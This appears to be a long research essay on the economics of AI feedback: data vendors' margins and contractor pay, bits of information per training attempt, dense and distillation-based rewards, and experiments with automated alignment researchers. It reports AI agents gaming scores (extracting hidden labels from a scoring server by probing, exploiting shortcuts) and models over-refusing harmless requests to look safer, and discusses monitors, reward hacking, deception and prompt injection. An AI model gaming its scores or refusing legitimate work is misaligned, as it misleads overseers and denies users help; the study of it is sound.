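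Models can write some tasks too, which would eventually reduce the need for experts. Kourabi and Patel describe a method, SWE-rebench, that starts from 450,000 changes to public software projects. A language model works out how to install each project, and a program then runs the project's tests. The method keeps a change only if at least one test fails beforehand, all the failing tests pass afterwards and nothing else breaks. This leaves about 21,000 tasks. The method relies on tests that programmers had already written, and lawyers' files don't include such tests. Kourabi and Patel found that people still wrote most rubrics, although some companies were trying to have models write them.

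### What the vendors keep

Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, and about 91 per cent of it came from AI model developers. That figure includes the money Mercor passes on to the people who do the work. According to 茄子, they receive about two-thirds of revenue, or roughly $410 million over the six months, which leaves about $205 million for everything else.

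Mercor plans to keep a larger share of its revenue. Its gross margin, the share left after the direct costs of the work, rose from about 27 per cent in 2025 to 33 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. It forecasts 46 per cent next year and 56 per cent in 2030. At 56 per cent, no more than 44 cents of each dollar could reach contractors, compared with about 67 cents now. Sales would have to grow by half for contractors as a group to earn what they earn today. At the current rate of sales growth, their total earnings could still rise.

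Owners have gained a great deal. Mercor was in talks in July at a valuation of about $20 billion, double its valuation the previous October. 钛媒体's *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷？* reports that the valuation of a smaller vendor, AfterQuery, rose from $300 million in April 2026 to $3.2 billion in September. Surge grew large without outside investors, and its founder, Edwin Chen, still owns about three-quarters of it, according to *Feeding the machine*, a feature on the industry.

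These valuations depend on a handful of customers who would like to pay less. Meta stopped working with Mercor after a security breach in March 2026 and hadn't resumed by July. Kourabi and Patel think Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment builders to make them compete and bring prices down. Palazzolo, in *The Enigma of the Data Labeling Startup Explosion*, doubts that the vendors have any lasting advantage over one another. Mercor expects model developers to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030, with AI start-ups and large companies in other industries providing the rest, but this forecast comes from material meant for investors.

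Exclusive contracts protect some vendors for now. Two founders told Barber and Denain that a developer pays four or five times as much for a task if no rival may buy it. A vendor therefore earns about as much from one exclusive sale at $4,500 as from selling a $1,000 task to four or five developers. A model learns the same thing from the task either way, so the exclusive buyer pays mostly to keep it from competitors. A vendor that can't get such a contract has good reason to sell to every developer.

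Some vendors also profit from cheap feedback by selling it as something more expensive. Jinyan Su, a post-training researcher quoted by Z Finance, describes small start-ups that sell almost entirely model-written data, which a person has at most glanced at. Recordings of an agent using a web browser cost them very little to make, and some use free accounts to do it. The vendor then keeps the savings from automation until the customer finds out. Chinese developers have begun to test for this by training a model with and without each supplier's data, and they drop suppliers whose data makes no difference.

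### Lawyers, copywriters and students

In October 2026, recruiters were offering lawyers up to $400 an hour to train AI models, physicists $170 and software engineers up to $120, according to Bloomberg figures in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Experts now make up 30 per cent of participants on Prolific, a British platform for this kind of work.

Advertised rates are a poor guide to what people take home. About 30,000 professionals work through Mercor each week, by the company's count. If they shared the $410 million evenly, each would have earned around $525 a week, or 80 minutes' pay at the lawyers' top rate of $400 an hour. The two figures may not cover quite the same months, and some contractors surely earn far more than others. But most can't be working anything close to full time at that rate.

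The job isn't dependable either. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (科技迷M, 2026) describes Katya, a content marketer who lost her work to ChatGPT and then found Mercor through an advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour or more. An AI interviewed her. She had to accept monitoring software on her computer, and nobody told her whose model she was training. She wrote sample requests and ideal answers, with detailed lists of what made an answer ideal. She liked the work, and the pay was good. The project paused two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor said it was over. Her next offer came on a Sunday evening, with a video briefing 45 minutes after she signed, and she worked until she had to sleep.

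People who did the earlier, simpler labelling earned much less. Fortune (2024) reports that OpenAI was criticised for using Kenyan workers paid less than $2 an hour to help make ChatGPT less toxic. One lawyer at $400 an hour costs as much as at least 200 of those workers. A vendor could therefore replace low-paid annotators with far fewer experts and still report higher revenue, so revenue growth doesn't show that the annotators have kept their jobs. Their work is also the easiest for a model to do. Some of the new work goes to countries with lower wages, because environment companies hire overseas developers to copy websites, but a person who used to mark toxic sentences may not be able to build a copy of a food delivery app.

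Layers of subcontracting can push pay down even when the developer pays well. Z Finance traces an order from a Beijing developer for 100,000 questions and answers on law, medicine and programming, at 50 yuan (about $7.40) each. The main contractor passed the work to regional firms for 30 yuan. Those firms passed it to campus agents for 12 to 15 yuan, and the students who did it got 1.5 to 3 yuan. The students received 3 to 6 per cent of the 5 million yuan budget.

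The quality suffered as a result. The developer checked only 3 to 5 per cent of the work, so subcontractors polished the first 5 per cent and filled in the rest with scripts. Replacing the students with an AI model would save the developer at most 3 of its 50 yuan in wages. Most of the saving would come from no longer paying three layers of middlemen, and the data would be unlikely to get worse. This is a single second-hand case, which the article presents as an example of how bad things can get. Still, it suggests that some of the human data AI judges now replace was never careful human work.

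### Chinese developers

Chinese developers need the same tasks and graders as American ones, and they buy many of them from the same companies. *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (EconoTimes, 2026) summarises a Forbes report that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data vendors. The evidence for that figure is weak, because it comes from two entrepreneurs who told Forbes they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. It also covers data labelling in general, with no separate figure for RL environments.

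Other figures are hard to reconcile with the $500 million estimate. 观察者网's *在华收入才占2%，美国政客也容不下* (2026) reports that only about 2 per cent of Mercor's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 came from China. That is at most $12 million for the quarter, so if Chinese developers do spend $500 million a year, more than nine-tenths of it goes to other vendors. Z Finance puts China's whole budget for advanced training data at no more than about 2 billion yuan, or $300 million. Either the $500 million and $300 million estimates cover different things, or one of them is wrong.

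Even the larger figure is small next to the $139 billion that Chinese technology companies are putting into AI this year, according to *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026). Stan quotes DeepSeek's founder as saying, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models". Cheaper feedback won't remove that limit, but buying tasks may be one of the better uses of a limited budget. Mercor says it had specialists write 1,928 tasks to train Qwen3.5, an open model from Alibaba. On a separate set of 480 tasks, the model's success rate on the first attempt rose from 16 to 27 per cent. At Barber and Denain's prices, the 1,928 tasks would cost between $400,000 and $4 million. The result comes from Mercor's own guide, which doesn't mention a purchase by Alibaba. Kourabi and Patel believe that environments from Surge contributed a lot to two other Chinese models, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6.

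Buying a dataset that another company has already found useful also saves a developer the time of discovering which kinds of task work. American developers who paid for that discovery would rather not share it. The founders of Scale and another vendor, Micro1, have attacked Mercor for selling to Chinese customers, according to Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*. Mercor's chief executive denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman, wants vendors to choose between American government contracts and Chinese customers that the Pentagon has listed as linked to China's military. Mercor seems to expect the trade to continue. It plans to open an office in Asia next year, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

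If Washington restricts these sales, Chinese vendors stand to gain. 硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports that they already charge 1,000 to 3,000 yuan for a record of a real user working through a task, and up to about 10,000 yuan for a complete piece of office work. That range is roughly $150 to $1,500, close to American prices per task. One vendor, UniPat, was reportedly negotiating a valuation of $2.5 billion when it was less than a year old.

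China's vendors are behind partly because cheap feedback was easy to get. For two years, many Chinese teams trained their models on the answers and reasoning of stronger ones. Z Finance estimates that this brought them to 80 or 90 per cent of the leading models' performance at very little cost. Few of these teams paid for expert networks or careful rubrics. When foreign companies then tightened access to their models, developers who wanted to go beyond imitation had few good suppliers at home.

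### Developers with little money

Small developers gain the most from cheap feedback in proportion to what they spend. Zhu and Kang cite SkyRL-SQL, a model that turns ordinary questions into database queries about as well as GPT-4o does. The computing to train it cost $360, and they estimate that producing its 600 training examples by hand would cost about $60,000. If a model could write equally good examples for $1 each (a hypothetical price), the total would fall from $60,360 to $960, which a university group could easily afford. A company that spends 5 per cent of its budget on data can save at most 5 per cent of its budget this way.

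Small developers can also get tasks without paying anyone to write them. The 21,000 coding tasks from SWE-rebench would cost $4 million to $43 million to buy at the prices Barber and Denain heard. Prime Intellect, an AI company, runs a public hub where people share environments. But at Erdil and colleagues' estimate of $2,400 in computing per task, training a leading model on all 21,000 SWE-rebench tasks would cost about $51 million. A small model costs far less to train but learns less. One founder told Barber and Denain that developers trailing the leaders are more interested in having their models imitate good attempts than in large-scale reinforcement learning, which is hard to run.

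This leaves small developers dependent on larger ones. The cheap model they use as a judge or teacher usually belongs to a company they would like to compete with, and that company can raise the price, forbid its use in training or withdraw it. Open models reduce this risk as long as someone keeps releasing good ones. Cheap feedback therefore helps small developers stay close behind the leaders much more than it helps them overtake anyone. That may be enough for academic alignment researchers, who seldom need the most capable model.

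### How much of the money goes to alignment

Very little of this spending is labelled as alignment. The environments that Barber and Denain's interviewees described teach models to do mathematics, write code, use websites and do office work. None of their examples teaches a model to be honest or to accept correction. One founder thought developers concentrate on "what's valuable and what is quantifiable", and office work is both. This is good evidence for the first view, at least about where the money for environments goes, because it is what we would expect if Wei is right about easily checked tasks.

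The labels hide some alignment work, though. After her first project ended, Katya rated conversations between a chatbot and real users, partly on whether the chatbot followed instructions and used a suitable tone. In 2022, OpenAI classed that kind of judgement as alignment, but a vendor would record it as another order from a model developer.

Part of the price of a coding task also pays for keeping the model from learning to cheat. Builders repair each task many times to stop models from gaming the grader, the problem that worried Barber and Denain's interviewees most. If a $1,000 task takes ten hours to build and four of those go into closing loopholes, $400 pays for that work. The developer would have bought those hours anyway, because a model doesn't learn to program if it learns to cheat instead.

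A low share of spending needn't mean a low share of effort, either. Leike describes how Anthropic trained its models not to blackmail people. Its own researchers made the examples with the help of synthetic data, and such work hardly appears in vendors' sales. An alignment team that relies on AI feedback may have a tiny data budget because the method works or because the company gives it little to spend, and the size of the budget doesn't show which.

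## How dense feedback changes the computing bill

Erdil and colleagues estimate that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing to train a model on one task. If the model could learn the same thing from half as many attempts, the developer would save $1,200, which is more than it would save by getting a $1,000 task for free. So for long tasks, how much a model learns from each attempt matters at least as much as the cost of the judgement.

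### Bits per attempt

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning yields remarkably little information for the computing it uses. He compares it with pretraining by measuring information in bits, where one bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss. Picking out one token from about 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but late in pretraining a model can already partly predict the next token, so seeing it adds only about 3 bits. In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, the model writes thousands of tokens and then receives only a pass or fail result. The first version of DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens on each AIME problem, and a later version used 23,000. Ord guesses that research engineering tasks that take a person about an hour and a half would each use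 a million tokens.

A pass-or-fail result carries a full bit only when the model passes half the time. If it passes with probability p, the average information in the result is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

At a pass rate of 2 per cent, this comes to 0.14 bits per attempt. A failure gives the model almost no information, and a success, which is much more informative, happens only about once in 50 attempts. If each attempt takes 100,000 tokens, the model gets 1.4 bits per million tokens, compared with about 3 million bits in pretraining.

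A rubric can carry more information. Ten independent items, each satisfied half the time, carry ten bits, but real items overlap and so carry less. Suppose half of a model's answers are good and half are bad, and a good answer satisfies each item 90 per cent of the time while a bad one satisfies it 10 per cent of the time. Each item is still satisfied half the time overall, but you can usually guess the tenth mark from the other nine, so all ten together carry only 5.7 bits.

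Adding up the marks also loses information. Ten marks can form 1,024 patterns but only 11 totals, so the total carries just 2.7 bits even when the items are independent.

| Feedback on a 100,000-token attempt | Bits per attempt | Bits per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail, 2% pass rate | 0.14 | 1.4 |
| Pass or fail, 12.5% pass rate | 0.54 | 5.4 |
| Pass or fail, 50% pass rate | 1 | 10 |
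| Total score on ten independent items | 2.7 | 27 |
| Ten separate marks, overlapping as above | 5.7 | 57 |
| Ten separate marks, independent | 10 | 100 |

### What the bits leave out

These figures are ceilings on what a model could learn, as Ord acknowledges. A model may not absorb all the information it gets, and some information is more useful than the rest. It is nearly always useful to know whether an attempt solved the problem, but not to know the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. A millionfold gap in bits therefore doesn't mean a millionfold gap in useful learning. If it did, the success of reasoning models would be hard to explain.

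Ord's explanation, still a hypothesis, is that reinforcement learning teaches narrow skills in great depth but adds little breadth. If it is right, it matters for alignment, because good behaviour has to carry over to situations that training didn't cover.

He has also estimated, from charts OpenAI published with its o1 model, that matching the gain from letting a model think 100 times longer takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the charts have few data points and no numbers on the computing axis. It cites a study in which an improved training recipe gained more than twice as much as a standard one from the same proportional increase in computing. OpenAI also had little reason to economise at first, when reinforcement learning was a small part of the cost of training. Since then, better algorithms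 and more varied tasks have probably improved the returns.

It is hard to be more certain than "probably". A researcher at Epoch AI guesses that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls about tenfold a year, with a likely range of twofold to fiftyfold, but warns that existing estimates don't fully capture improvements in post-training.

Feedback can become denser without any change to the grader if models solve problems in fewer tokens. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to solve 27 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score, according to Epoch AI. If attempts during training shrank by the same factor, each pass or fail would provide almost nine times as much information per token.

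Developers can also push pass rates towards 50 per cent. A model trained with DeepSeek's GRPO algorithm learns nothing from a task when every attempt fails. With eight attempts and a 2 per cent pass rate, that happens 85 per cent of the time. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, deal with this by changing where an attempt starts. If a coding model fails a task six or seven times out of eight, they replay the opening of a successful attempt and let the model continue from there. If it nearly always succeeds, they give it the opening of a failed attempt.

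With this method, which still used pass-or-fail feedback, a model with 14 billion parameters reached the ordinary method's best score in 66 hours instead of 133. A model with 32 billion parameters took 173 hours instead of 268.

### A score for every step

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same credit. If a model sets up a problem correctly but makes a mistake in the last line, training discourages the correct lines along with the wrong one. Process reward models, which score each step, are meant to fix this. Lightman and colleagues paid people for the step labels in 2023, and researchers have since looked for automatic substitutes.

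A common substitute is to stop an answer partway, have the model finish it several times, and count how often it gets the right result. If three of four continuations succeed from one point and only one of four from the next, the step in between was probably a mistake. This method needs no human labeling, but the model has to write all the continuations.

In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) counted the tokens this uses. They stopped each answer at five points and sampled four continuations from each point. If the points are evenly spaced, the continuations add up to ten times the length of the original answer. This is consistent with the researchers' measurement that continuations made up 91 per cent of all generated tokens. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which of the two methods ranked higher depended entirely on how the researchers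 counted.

| What the two methods had in common | Accuracy with step scores, compared with final-answer scores |
|---|---|
| Number of training updates | 1.5 points higher |
| Training time on the same chips | 7.8 points lower |
| Number of generated tokens | 14.3 points lower |

For the same number of tokens, ordinary GRPO made 584 updates and the step-by-step method made 50. The methods differ less in training time because chips can generate many continuations at once and don't have to train on them. Using one continuation per stopping point instead of four narrowed the step-by-step method's deficit to 2.2 points at equal training time.

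Singh and colleagues got a small gain by instead using a simple predictor to choose problems that the model would solve about half the time. Accuracy improved by 0.8 to 1.7 points for the same number of tokens, but doubling the initial learning rate came within half a point of that result. Most of their models were small, though dense rewards gave no benefit in 43 runs on a 7-billion-parameter model either. The experiment is strong evidence against this way of producing step scores, and a good reason to distrust any saving measured only in training steps.

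There may be cheaper ways to score steps. In *SWE-TRACE* (2026), a model judges coding agents' steps against a rubric, without needing continuations. Compared with training on test results alone, this raised the share of software issues the agents resolved by 2.4 to 2.7 percentage points, and the smaller agent used about 10 per cent fewer tokens per issue. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier results for process reward models are mixed.

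### Rubrics and written critiques

Rubrics provide more information with each attempt, but running the judge takes additional computing. *Open Rubric System* (2026) used a judge with 235 billion parameters, and scoring took 45 per cent of the training time. If a rubric doubles the computing used per attempt, it has to halve the number of attempts needed to keep total computing the same.

The overlap between criteria offers one way to cut that cost. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, borrow a method from educational testing, where some exam questions separate strong students from weak ones better than others do. They first measured the overlap by taking one answer that satisfied a criterion and one that didn't, and using the verdicts on the other criteria to predict which was which. The predictions were right 66 per cent of the time, compared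 with 50 per cent for guessing. On average, real criteria therefore overlap less than those in the example above, though some repeat one another. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) treats such repeats as a single block.

Yazdani and colleagues then had the judge check only the criteria likely to tell the current answers apart. A model trained with half the usual number of checks scored within 0.1 points of one trained on the full rubric. They ran each version only once, so a difference that small means little. The method does halve the computing needed for judging, but the model still has to write just as many answers.

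To get more out of rubric scores, Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, train on one group of criteria at a time instead of adding up the scores for all of them. On HealthBench, this gave better results and more efficient training at four model sizes. A rubric can also make a cheaper judge good enough. Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics improved the accuracy of judges of every size, and the smallest improved most.

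A written critique can carry far more information than a series of scores. When a program crashes, the error message might report a division by zero on line 73 and give the input that caused it. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduces all this to "fail". In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) use the model as its own teacher, whose only advantage is seeing the error message. They show the model its failed attempt together with the message and calculate how likely it would now be to write each token. Training then discourages the tokens that the message made less likely and encourages alternatives that it made more likely.

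Dense feedback adds little computing, because a model can reread an existing text all at once but has to write a new one token by token. On competitive programming problems, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with dense feedback matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many attempts, and eventually reached 48.8 per cent against GRPO's 41.2.

The method can also work without error messages, by showing the model a successful attempt at the same question. In one chemistry test, a model trained this way for an hour scored 68 per cent, while the better of two GRPO versions scored 57.5 per cent after five hours. But on biology questions, GRPO was ahead after five hours for both models that Hübotter and colleagues tested. *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) reports that written critiques more than halved the number of training steps in a different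 setting, where one model learns to write prompts for another.

### A teacher for every token

The largest reported savings come from on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model grades every token the student writes. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025) reports three savings figures, which measure different things.

Alibaba's Qwen3 developers reported the best-known saving in computing. They used reinforcement learning to raise a model's score on the AIME maths exam from 55 per cent to 67.6 per cent, which took 17,920 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip working for an hour). On-policy distillation raised the same starting model's score to 74.4 per cent in 1,800 GPU-hours, about a tenth as many.

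Thinking Machines Lab then tried a similar recipe and raised a model's score from 60 to 70 per cent. It estimates that this took 9 to 30 times less computing than training on more of a teacher's finished answers would have. The lower figure applies if those answers already exist, and the higher one if the teacher has to write them. Nobody ran that alternative, so the amount of computing it would need is an extrapolation. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the result as independent confirmation of Qwen's.

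The third figure is a 50- to 100-fold saving in compute. The researchers trained a model in mathematics with 70 steps of reinforcement learning, then used it to teach a fresh copy of the original. The copy caught up in fewer than ten steps, with shorter attempts and smaller batches. This saving applies to passing on a skill through distillation, after a teacher has already learned it. If the reinforcement learning cost $1 million, training the copy would cost another $10,000 to $20,000, for a total of slightly more than $1 million.

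Dense feedback from a stronger model helps followers more than the leader, which has no stronger model to learn from. Followers can use any stronger model whose token probabilities they can access, which usually means one with downloadable weights.

Dense grading can also reduce the number of tasks needed for training. Thinking Machines Lab trained a student model on 5,120 graded attempts at a single mathematics problem, and the student came close to its teacher's score on the AIME. A model trained so many times on one problem with reinforcement learning tends to memorise the answer.

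Later tests suggest that most of the thousand signals in a thousand-token answer repeat one another, much as rubric items do. Yao, Dou and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation*, trained a small student model on the openings of a fixed set of answers. Grading tokens beyond about the first 1,000 added little. The later tokens were still useful on their own, since training on any quarter of a 4,096-token passage closed about 92 per cent of the gap between student and teacher in that quarter. It also closed 47 to 70 per cent of the gap in the three quarters the student hadn't trained on.

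Yao and colleagues therefore cut most batches of answers short at random and let some run to full length. In mathematics, this gave slightly better accuracy with about 45 per cent of the usual computation per update, and in programming it gave similar results with about 60 per cent.

Grading every token can lower a student's score. In *DIAL-OPD* (2026), a student with 0.6 billion parameters scored 38.4 per cent when it trained on a random 80 per cent of its tokens and 30.2 per cent when it trained on all of them, perhaps because a student that small can't use everything a larger teacher offers. In *Not Every Token Is Worth Distilling*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) kept only the most informative 10 per cent of positions, which beat full grading in seven of eight comparisons and tied in the eighth. Both methods still require the student to write the whole answer, so they mainly improve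 what it learns for the money. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that the best teacher also changes with the size of the student and the difficulty of the question.

### Dense feedback for alignment

Nearly all the savings above come from mathematics, programming and science questions. These subjects have answer keys, which researchers need to show that two models are equally good before comparing their computing costs. The evidence therefore favours capabilities partly because capabilities are easier to measure.

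The clearest alignment result in the same work is about following instructions. After Thinking Machines Lab trained a model on the company's internal documents, the model's score on an instruction-following test fell from 85 to 79 per cent. The researchers then used the original model as a teacher, which raised the score to 83 per cent, and the model kept what it had learned about the company. A developer can use this method to repair behaviour that later training has damaged, as long as it kept a copy of the model from before the damage.

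Safety training can use a teacher that costs even less to obtain, a frozen copy of the model being trained. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) instruct the copy to refuse harmful requests, and train the model to match the copy without showing the model that instruction. A second instruction, for harmless requests, keeps the model from refusing too much. Across five models, this method balanced safety and reasoning better than training on finished examples did. The paper also cites a study in which token-by-token feedback worked better for safety than sparse rewards did.

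The useful signal was concentrated at the start of the answer. The copy and the model disagreed most over the first ten tokens, where an answer opens with a word like "Sure" or begins to refuse, and much less after about the thirtieth. *EOPSA* (2026) reports that once the student has started to comply, the teacher's guidance breaks down and many of the remaining grades concern style. Training refusal may therefore need only short attempts, which would take very little compute, but thirty tokens are probably too few to judge honesty over a long conversation.

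Some researchers have begun to work on that harder kind of problem. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) describes a method that rewards each step of a model's reasoning for being faithful, which is close to honesty. During training, the model generated 204 to 337 tokens per sample, compared with 1,027 to 1,805 with GRPO. The method also has to run a separate model to score the steps, so it saves less computing than the token counts suggest.

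*RUBAS* (2026) uses rubrics to train agents to act safely, and *BALTO* (2026) rewards individual tokens to reduce made-up facts. Both describe their subject as underexplored. *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026) applies token-level teaching to a written constitution. Alignment researchers can use dense feedback, but so far they have much less evidence about how much computing it saves.

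Self-teaching could still favour alignment in one respect. A leading developer has no stronger model to teach its own model mathematics, but it can write an instruction that makes its model behave better, then train the model to behave that way without it. The result depends on how well the instruction works. Fu and colleagues tested instructions that turned unsafe answers into safe ones for 9 to 78 per cent of harmful requests, and more effective instructions produced less harmful trained models. If no instruction can get a model to admit what it doesn't know, token-by-token grading has no example of that behaviour to train it on.

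Dense grading also adds no new information about what people want. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) argues that making a very capable system safe would require its designers to convey an impractically large number of bits about their real goals. A teacher can grade a million tokens using a two-page list of principles, but every grade draws on the same two pages and the teacher's existing understanding of them. If the teacher misreads a principle, the student gets the same mistake in every answer where that principle applies. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) also warns that a model can gradually become misaligned over many rounds of teaching itself, even when each round looks harmless.

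## Whether alignment can be scored cheaply

No matter how dense the feedback is, a person or an automated system has to tell good behaviour from bad. Some people think cheap feedback mainly speeds up capabilities, and others think it mainly helps alignment. They disagree most about how much of alignment research needs humans to make that judgement. Anthropic ran two relevant experiments in 2026. In each, researchers gave AI agents an alignment problem and an automatic score, then checked whether a better score meant a better result.

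### A problem with hidden answers

In April, Wen and colleagues set their agents a problem called weak-to-strong supervision. People may one day have to train models that know more than they do, and their feedback will then contain mistakes. Researchers imitate this by having a small model, in place of people, label the training data, with some errors, and training a larger model on those labels. The aim is for the larger model to end up better than the small one.

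The score is called "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (best possible accuracy − teacher's accuracy)

The best possible accuracy is what the same student reaches when it trains on correct labels. Suppose the teacher picks the better of two chatbot answers 60 per cent of the time, and the student's best possible accuracy is 80 per cent. A student that learns from the teacher and reaches 75 per cent has recovered three-quarters of the gap, so its PGR is 0.75.

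Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, sharing findings and code through a forum. A remote server held the correct labels and returned only a score. After 800 agent-hours and about $18,000, the best method reached 0.97. In the made-up example, those scores would correspond to 64.6 and 79.4 per cent accuracy.

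People could follow what the agents had done. One method, which scored 0.75, kept only the half of the training examples whose labels best matched those of similar examples, with similarity measured inside the larger model.

The comparison favors the agents because the two people were tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked, so the test set became more like practice material, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge.

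Testing the methods on new tasks better shows how well they work. Anthropic reports that the best one scored 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code, which was still double the human baseline. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code.

Wen and colleagues also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems. It improved the result by 0.5 points, within the noise. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* says the effect vanished in production. That is a little strong, because Wen and colleagues tested only one method, with a very simple way of reading the model's preferences. Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective method, but the technical account identifies it as one that scored 0.78, not 0.97. Still, a high score on small models didn't guarantee a gain on a large one.

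The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so the student could ignore its teacher. In coding, agents ran the programs to see which ones worked. Some extracted the correct labels from the scoring server by changing a single prediction and checking whether the score went up.

Wen and colleagues hadn't predicted any of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when agents were allowed about ten across hundreds of hours of work. Some of the tricks also worked on the harder questions set aside to catch overfitting. The researchers disqualified the entries they caught, and Anthropic concludes that people still need to inspect both the results and the methods.

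PGR has a more basic limit. Researchers can calculate it only because they have the correct answers and are hiding them. Anthropic calls the problem "unusually well-suited to automation" because it can be scored this way. But when people know less than the model, nobody has the answers. Anthropic hopes that a method that works on many tasks with hidden answers will also work on tasks where nobody has them, such as training agents to judge research plans. The drop in PGR from 0.97 on chat to 0.47 on code is a reason to be cautious about whether methods will carry over.

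### Ten failures that people can already recognise

Developers also have to deal with failures they know how to spot, such as flattery. In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave agents ten of these to work on:

- sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong)
- jailbreaks
- prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document or web page)
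- power seeking
- deception
- claims that a source doesn't support
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking
- concealing uncertainty

Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. In each attempt, an agent proposed a training method, used it to train a small open model for about half an hour on one chip, and received a score.

Each failure had three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, a separate evaluator took the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score, and calculated what share of it the method had closed. The method's overall score was the geometric mean of those shares. A method that closed 60, 60 and 10 per cent of the gaps would score 33 per cent, whereas the ordinary average would be 43. A method that made no progress on one benchmark would score zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by fixing one benchmark and neglecting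 the others.

The agents knew the names of these benchmarks but never saw the test questions. For each failure, one more benchmark was hidden from them entirely. A monitoring model read their code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model's answers.

On all ten failures, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The methods the researchers picked for further tests also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They nearly always did better under Petri, an auditing tool in which one model invents situations meant to provoke bad behaviour and a judge model rates the response.

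The improvements were uneven. On Petri's scale of 1 to 10, where 10 is the worst, the rating for prompt injection fell from 8.7 to 2.1, but the rating for deception fell only from 7.5 to 5.7. On sycophancy, the best method closed 26 per cent of the gap on the benchmarks. Dense feedback seems to have helped here. When the agents could train only by imitating examples, they closed 4.5 per cent of the gap, and letting the model also learn from a copy of itself raised this to 18.7 per cent. Each of these figures comes from a single run.

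### How the agents compared with people

Chen and colleagues paid 28 experienced researchers to propose methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. On all seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, and a researcher cost $150. Five agents running for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours. The $4 excludes the chips used for training, which April's $22 included, so the two figures aren't comparable.

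The people had a serious handicap, however, because they couldn't test and revise their ideas. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on general capabilities and improved the score. A researcher who saw that result would normally revise the idea and try again.

The agents' score is also the best of about 150 noisy results. If 150 methods were equally good and each measurement had a standard error of three points, the highest score would be about eight points too high. This doesn't undermine the results on the hidden benchmarks, because nobody used those to choose the top-scoring method. The experiment is therefore good evidence that agents can find fixes that work, but weaker evidence that they are better at it than people. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find.

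### What the score left out

Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), a summary for general readers, says the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities", but in the full results all ten reported methods lowered the models' scores on following precise instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The methods still passed the capability check because it used only 200 questions on this skill, too few to detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. Scores on general knowledge mostly held steady. The fixes may still have imposed an alignment tax, or loss of capability, that the check was too coarse to measure.

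Leaving out a benchmark could do more harm. When Chen and colleagues gave one team a single prompt-injection benchmark, the team's best method closed 71 per cent of the gap on it. The same method closed 2 per cent of the gap on a second prompt-injection benchmark and −12 per cent on a third, where the model got worse. The researchers repeated the test with three teams, each given a different jailbreak benchmark. Every team improved its score on its own benchmark, but the average change on the measures it hadn't seen was close to zero.

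A model can also look safer simply by refusing more requests. In a larger experiment, twelve agents spent a week training a 32-billion-parameter model against a Petri audit of ten kinds of bad behaviour. The highest score was 48, but the evaluator rejected that model because it refused too many harmless requests. The best model it accepted scored 21.6. Of the 73 models it rejected, 69 refused too many harmless requests.

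A usable score for these failures therefore needs a varied set of benchmarks, along with checks on what the fix makes worse. People had to build and validate these benchmarks and checks, and running them sometimes took a lot of compute. Each of the twelve agents had eight chips for the week, or about 16,000 chip-hours in total.

### A weaker model working on a stronger one

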